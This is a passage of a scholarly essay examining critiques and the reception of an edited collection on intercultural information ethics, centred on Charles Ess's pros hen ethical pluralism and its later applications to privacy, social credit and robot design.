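The philosopher Kei Hiruta replied to Ess in 2006. Capurro reports that Hiruta questioned whether *pros hen* pluralism is necessary or even desirable, and found it unclear which ethical points cultures are supposed to share. Hiruta also objected to the political part of Ess's case. Ess moved away from the political justifications in his 2007 response, but returned to them in 2020, when he again warned that relativism can encourage violence. He also offered possible shared values suggested by other scholars, including the Golden Rule, fairness, trust and the value of life. These are reasonable suggestions, but a position on software licences would need much more than the Golden Rule to support it.

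Capurro sees a contradiction in calling two positions irreducibly different and also complementary. He compares the problem to that of scientific theories with no common measure. Ess can answer with Aristotle's example of "healthy," which means different things when applied to a diet and an appetite. Neither meaning reduces to the other, but both relate to health. Capurro also wants Ess to show where the common focus lies, which is harder. Everyone knows what a healthy body is without reference to diet, but it is much less clear what privacy is apart from how different cultures understand it. Capurro would look for common ground in something deeper than norms, the experience all people have of living a finite life in a shared world. That experience is universal, but it is even further removed from practical rules, such as those about databases.

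Pak-Hang Wong, who works on Confucian information ethics, put several objections to Ess at a symposium in Oxford in December 2019. One was that people could use *pros hen* pluralism to justify clear moral evils. Ess accepts this and compares pluralism to just war theory, which permits some unintended civilian deaths and which governments have cynically exploited. He argues that any doctrine can be misused, and that people with good practical judgement can recognise their errors and avoid repeating them. He gives the same answer to Wong's complaint that pluralism leaves too much room for different ideas of the good.

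The answer is incomplete because people need a standard for recognising errors. A censor could call a ban on criticism the local interpretation of free speech, and the advice to use good judgement gives no reason to reject this. Wong's remaining objection was that pluralists cannot resolve conflicts over violence against women, racism or genocide, where people have to take a stand. Ess agrees that people sometimes must take a stand, even if this "might shade into an ethical monism". He starts from human freedom and derives equality, respect and rights from it, including a right to disobey. This commitment gives him an answer to the censor, but it comes from outside the theory.

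Ess therefore describes his pluralism as one tool among several, and as "at best a necessary, but not a sufficient condition" for resolving such conflicts. Even "necessary" may be too strong. He reports elsewhere that China accepted international protections for medical research subjects because it wanted to join the World Trade Organization, although these protections were alien to its philosophical traditions. That agreement did not require a shared norm, though one might make it last longer.

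Ayesha Gautam and Deepa Singh raised the theory's Western origins in a 2021 journal issue that Ess edited. Ess had argued in 2020 that a concept does not become imperialistic merely by coming from the West, and that Confucian, Daoist, Buddhist and Islamic thinkers had developed similar forms of pluralism. In his introduction to the issue, *2021 Summer Issue Special*, Ess (2021) calls Gautam and Singh "absolutely correct" that his version risks remaining exclusively Western. They propose *samvād*, an Indian tradition of structured dialogue in which participants keep their differences and let context, not principles fixed beforehand, shape their relationship. This is a serious criticism by the preface's own standard, because the editors ask people to reason from their own sources, and an Indian reader should not have to start from Aristotle.

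Ess also accepts a criticism from the political scientist Anne Boily. Aristotle could point to a single "one" because he believed nature gives human beings a fixed purpose, a belief few people now hold. Boily suggests that any common human aim will have to emerge over time, through dialogue and shared practice. *Global Information Ethics*, a critique in Persian by Baradaran Nikou, Mousavi and Alasti, likewise concludes that the challenges to Ess's project show how to strengthen it and do not defeat it.

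### Norms that people happen to share

Hongladarom (2021), in *Charles Ess's Pros Hen Ethical Pluralism*, gives the most definite account of the "one". He adapts the Indian parable of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant and quarrel about what it is like. In his version, the elephant is the set of norms that people around the world happen to share at present. People share these norms because they trade and communicate with one another, and they have expressed many of the norms in international agreements. Hongladarom does not claim that reason requires these norms or that they will last.

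He tests this on the traditional Thai conception of privacy, in which people with more power had more privacy, and the liberal one, in which everyone has the same right to it. Hongladarom admits that the two are too different to share an endpoint, so each society would have its own "one", though both could agree on something more general, such as the wrongness of killing or cheating. He thinks the older view is losing influence in Thailand, and cites the youth protests of 2020 as a sign that younger Thais want a more equal society. A country that insisted on granting privacy by rank would find it hard to take part in the global community.

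This invites the objection, which goes back to David Hume, that one cannot derive what people ought to do from a description of what they do. Hongladarom replies that a norm is justified when it helps people reach the goals they cherish. Members of a modern society want to live as equals, and they ought to respect privacy because doing so helps them achieve that. The argument works for people who have that goal, but a Thai aristocrat who cherishes rank could use the same reasoning to defend privilege. Hongladarom also says that the good life is objectively good for everyone, whether or not they believe it. This would answer the aristocrat if Hongladarom specified what the good life consists in, but he does not.

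Hongladarom accepts that his view makes morality depend on history. If a time machine returned Europe to the Middle Ages, along with its medieval beliefs, privacy would no longer be everyone's right there. He considers this harmless, because people who have enjoyed equal rights are unlikely to give them up. But the same difficulty arises in ordinary history, since on this view a Thai who demanded equal privacy before the idea had spread would have been mistaken, however good the argument. He does say that disagreement and persuasion are also part of social reality. A reformer could perhaps appeal to goals that people already have but that existing norms serve badly, and this seems the most promising way to develop his theory.

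Ess welcomed the reinterpretation as an important modification and did not press the objection about "is" and "ought". The reinterpretation would explain how the editors could condemn software piracy before any dialogue, since governments and a worldwide industry had already adopted the rule against it. But Burk's chapter describes how the United States and Europe spread their rules partly through treaties and trade. Hongladarom maintains that Thai attitudes to privacy are changing for several reasons, not merely through imposition. If the "one" is whatever people now agree on, then how freely they came to agree matters a great deal.

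## How was the book received, and what place does it have in its field?

The first reviewers recommended the book, with reservations. Rachel Bridgewater (2007), a librarian at Washington State University Vancouver, reviewed it for *Issues in Science and Technology Librarianship* and considered whether university libraries should buy the 222-page book, which was priced at $165. She found the editors' case for an intercultural approach persuasive and the approach unique. She advised any academic library that supports courses in information or computer ethics to consider buying the book, and thought it could also serve general philosophy courses.

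Bridgewater, a university librarian, complained mainly that the index was too thin to lead readers to particular concepts. This is a real handicap in an edited collection, because readers who want to compare what the contributors think about the self, or about copying, have to search several chapters. The preface partly makes up for it by pointing out links between chapters. Bridgewater also warned that the eight theoretical chapters could be "quite daunting", since they require some grasp of both philosophy and information technology. She found the other six a little easier. Hongladarom had hoped in 2005 to reach executives and policymakers as well as academics, but probably few of them would get through the theoretical chapters.

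Capurro called the book "an outstanding contribution" to intercultural information ethics and wanted it to become required reading in information ethics courses. Most of his review summarises the chapters without disputing them. His one criticism was that Eastern Europe, the Arab world, India, Latin America and Africa were "almost absent or underrepresented", though he thought this was to be expected in such a young field.

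The criticism is fair, and he could have gone further. Only Paterson's chapter is devoted to Africa, and the Arab world appears mainly in healthcare scenarios written by three academics at British universities. Bridgewater's list of the contributors' countries includes neither China nor Japan. In their preface, Hongladarom and Ess had to rely on articles published elsewhere for current attitudes to privacy in those two countries.

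A promotional page for the book quotes both reviewers selectively. It joins the sentences before and after Capurro's remarks on the gaps without marking the cut, and it keeps Bridgewater's praise of the introduction but omits the comments on the index and the difficult chapters. In the first testimonial, Hongladarom himself predicts "broad appeal". The page also has a neutral line from Book News and a single sentence from a 2008 review in the *British Journal of Educational Technology*, which calls the essays "diverse and instructive", though one sentence chosen for an advertisement is poor evidence of the reviewer's overall opinion.

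Capurro was also connected to the book, since the editors had taken their name for the field from him. His praise shows that the people building the field welcomed the book. Bridgewater's review is better evidence of how people outside the field saw it.

### Was it the first of its kind?

When Ess announced the book in January 2007, he wrote that "to our knowledge" no earlier anthology had approached information ethics from such a wide range of perspectives, including Asian and African perspectives and those of marginalised peoples in developed countries. A marketing summary in a library catalogue describes the book as "the first publication that takes a genuinely global approach" to the ethics of ICTs, without Ess's qualification.

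The main rival is the Karlsruhe symposium of October 2004. Capurro (2007) reports in *The Promising Field of Intercultural Information Ethics*, his introduction to the resulting volume, that the symposium brought together some fifty scholars from twenty countries, including Argentina, Cameroon, China, India, Mexico and South Africa. The *International Review of Information Ethics* published the proceedings online, and a selection appeared in 2007 as the book *Localizing the Internet*.

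That selection covers several of the regions that Capurro found missing from Hongladarom and Ess's collection. Willy Jackson and Issiaka Mandé analyse African websites and find that Africans often use them to maintain ties within particular communities, including those abroad, and less often for exchange between cultures. Daniel Pimienta writes about an online community in Latin America and the Caribbean, and Hugo Alberto Figueroa Alcántara about social movements and collective identity on the internet. In a chapter from China, Lü Yao-huai recommends *shen du*, the ideal of watching over oneself when alone, for people who are anonymous online and may be beyond the law's reach.

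If the 2004 proceedings count as an anthology, then Hongladarom and Ess were not the first to cover so much of the world. Ess must have known about the proceedings, since he contributed a chapter to *Localizing the Internet*, as did Grodzinsky and Tavani. His claim is easier to defend if "range" refers to moral traditions. Many of the Karlsruhe papers are about the internet's effects on society or about policy, such as whether poor countries should regulate cheap phone calls over the internet. In contrast, Hongladarom and Chokvasin argue at length from Buddhist premises, and Kvasny and van der Velden add the African American and Aboriginal users whom Ess had in mind. The book was therefore probably the first printed collection with this mixture, a much smaller distinction than the catalogue summary suggests.

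Two issues of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* had also introduced the subject before the book appeared. Ess edited the first, in 2005, on privacy in China, Japan and Thailand. It was narrower than the book, but it included scholars from China and Japan writing about their own countries, which the book lacked. Lü described how the Chinese word *yinsi*, which used to mean a shameful secret, had come to cover any personal information that someone wants to keep from others. Makoto Nakada and Takanori Tamura examined how a Japanese newspaper reported a murder. Printing personal details about the victims invaded their privacy by modern standards, but by older Japanese standards it warned readers of a moral breakdown.

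The field recommends dialogue between cultures, and Nakada, Tamura and Capurro originally wrote their contributions as a dialogue. They appeared as separate articles, and in his survey *Intercultural Information Ethics*, Capurro regretted that the conventions of Western academic publishing had prevented them from printing the dialogue.

Luciano Floridi and Julian Savulescu edited the second issue in 2006, after a 2005 conference in Oxford. The conference organisers had asked whether information ethics might be biased in favour of Western values. The issue included Ess's article on ethical pluralism and Hiruta's reply, so the theory behind the book's preface was in print before the book.

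Africa soon received more attention too. The first African Information Ethics Conference opened in Pretoria on 5 February 2007, five days after Ess's announcement. It produced a declaration on information ethics in Africa and a network of scholars to continue the work. Capurro's keynote address was on *ubuntu*, which Burk's chapter covers only briefly.

### Brey's alternative

The editors assume that people can judge one another's practices across cultures without a single code, but they say little about how. Philip Brey, a philosopher of technology, addressed this in *Is Information Ethics Culture-Relative?* (2007), published in a journal issue that Ess guest-edited. Brey distinguishes descriptive relativism, the claim that cultures in fact have deeply different moral principles, from metaethical relativism, the claim that a moral judgement can be true or justified in one society and false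 or unjustified in another.

Brey tests the descriptive claim by asking whether a culture has a concept similar to the Western one, whether its laws and written rules embody the principle, and whether people act on it and disapprove of those who don't. The modern Japanese word for privacy, *puraibashii*, for instance, comes from English, although people in Japan already had customs that restricted what others may look at. Brey concludes that descriptive relativism is true of privacy, intellectual property and freedom of information. He rightly calls this assessment preliminary, because his only case for intellectual property is China, where he relies on one journalist's observations.

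Brey denies that disagreement about moral principles proves metaethical relativism, the view that no principle is valid everywhere. A better argument, from the philosophers David Wong and Gilbert Harman, is that moral systems serve different conceptions of the good, and that nobody has given good reasons for ranking one of these conceptions far above the rest. Brey accepts that conclusive proof may be impossible, but an outsider can still ask whether a rule achieves what its defenders want. If officials censor the internet to keep society stable, a critic can argue that censorship causes resentment and makes society less stable. The critic can also question the conception of the good itself, but only after understanding the moral system it belongs to.

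This would improve the editors' treatment of software piracy. They imagine a culture where people copy programs as homage. A critic of that culture would have to show that copying damages something its people care about, perhaps the livelihood of the makers they want to honour. The critic might well succeed, but the editors could not assume that in advance.

Brey cites Hongladarom's earlier work on the internet but does not discuss the collection, so his middle position between relativism and a single code resembles the editors' but is not evidence of their influence. Following other scholars, he writes that the Buddhist idea of the self conflicts with the Western notion of privacy. He could have used Hongladarom's chapter here, because its distinction between the conventional and ultimate levels is a direct answer to that claim.

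Brey also wanted a narrower field than Capurro did. He thought its scholars should interpret, compare and criticise moral systems and work out rules for dealings between cultures, but leave the effects of technology to social scientists. By that definition, much of the collection, including Kvasny's research on how low-income Americans experience the internet, would belong to another discipline.

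### Who used the chapters?

Capurro made the fullest use of the book, in his survey of the field for *The Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics* (2008). He lists the collection among his main sources and discusses all fourteen chapters. He relies entirely on Yamamoto and Karaman for Turkey and on van der Velden for Australia. His discussion of Hongladarom's chapter is one of the longest, and he connects the chapter to his own philosophy by describing compassion as the "basic mood" in which Buddhists experience the world.

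He takes from Magnani the idea of a "moral mediator", an object or structure that has ethical effects whether or not anyone intended them. For example, a shopping website processes customers' payments, but its policies also influence how they behave.

Much of this is summary, and some of it repeats his review almost word for word. In the online version, a passage on Søraker appears under the heading "Gender Issues" and begins with "the first part of the volume", though it has nothing to do with gender and no volume is under discussion. The handbook was also connected to the collection, as Tavani, one of the handbook's two editors, had co-written a chapter of it. Still, the survey introduced the chapters to readers who might never have opened the book. It also shows that the gaps Capurro had criticised were not unique to the collection. Even with the other conferences and journal issues included,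 he found Africa and Latin America underrepresented and the Arab world and Eastern Europe missing.

### Social credit and robots

By 2020 Ess was writing about "intercultural digital ethics", and scholars had begun to apply his pluralism to newer technologies. Boily, whose criticism of Aristotle's "one" Ess accepted, developed this pluralism in a doctoral thesis meant to guide policymakers through the ethics of artificial intelligence. The 2021 journal issue on Ess's work included two further applications, which he summarises in his introduction.

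Rockwell Clancy applied the theory to China's social credit system, under which the authorities rate people's trustworthiness and reward or penalize their conduct. Western critics usually see a clash between privacy and state control. Clancy thinks comparing values explains little, because values are a poor guide to the boundaries between cultures. In their values, people in China are closer to people in Zimbabwe than to people in Hong Kong or Singapore.

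He looks instead for a problem that every large society has to solve, and finds it in getting strangers to cooperate. In the West, he argues, belief in a god who watches and punishes everyone helped people trust strangers of the same faith. In China, trust depended on family and locality, and it weakened when people moved to large, anonymous cities. Social credit is an attempt to replace that trust. The "one" that both societies aim for is therefore large-scale cooperation.

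Clancy says that he is explaining the system, not defending it. Societies can share a problem without sharing norms, since a dictatorship and a democracy can both get strangers to cooperate. His account may help a Western critic see why some Chinese people would want such a system, but it gives no reason to think that the system treats them fairly. Hongladarom, in the same issue, thinks China's need to trade and communicate with other countries obliges it to accept largely the same norms as they do. That is optimistic, because foreign companies can trade with a country whose government keeps its citizens under surveillance.

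Qin Zhu, Tom Williams and Ruchen Wen considered how to design robots that can respond to moral situations. They draw on moral theories based on roles, because a robot may act as a nurse in one setting and a companion in another. Western versions tend to start from general duties attached to a role, whereas Confucians learn what a role requires through particular relationships. Zhu and his colleagues suggest that designers use both. They also report the worry that role-based morality can oppress people who perform their roles in unusual ways, such as sexual minorities. Ess adds the case of Antigone, who must either disobey her ruler or neglect her duty to her dead brother. A robot nurse would face a milder conflict if a patient asked for a diagnosis that the family wanted to keep secret, and a designer who combined the two traditions would still have to decide which role should come first.

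Søraker's chapter, like this work, uses Confucian ideas about relationships to rethink the ethics of machines. But Ess does not mention Søraker in his introduction, and he credits his own understanding of the relational self to his teachers Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames. His references include his own 2006 article and Hongladarom's work on the Thai internet, but not the 2007 collection. The documented connection to social credit and robots is therefore Ess's theory of pluralism, which he developed mainly outside the book.

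In *Intercultural Information Ethics Applied to the Data Colonialism Concept*, a paper for a 2023 conference on computer ethics, Jonas Ferrigolo Melo of the University of Porto counts the collection among the "foundational works" of the field. He discusses the theory that companies now take personal data much as colonial powers took land. Melo repeats a comparison between the terms of service that users accept without reading and the *Requerimiento*, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read out in Spanish to people who did not know the language. He argues that scholars should study such practices in light of local views on privacy and consent, and he is especially concerned about Chinese surveillance technology in Africa.

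Paterson had already warned of "information colonialism" in the collection itself, but Melo does not cite that chapter or any other.
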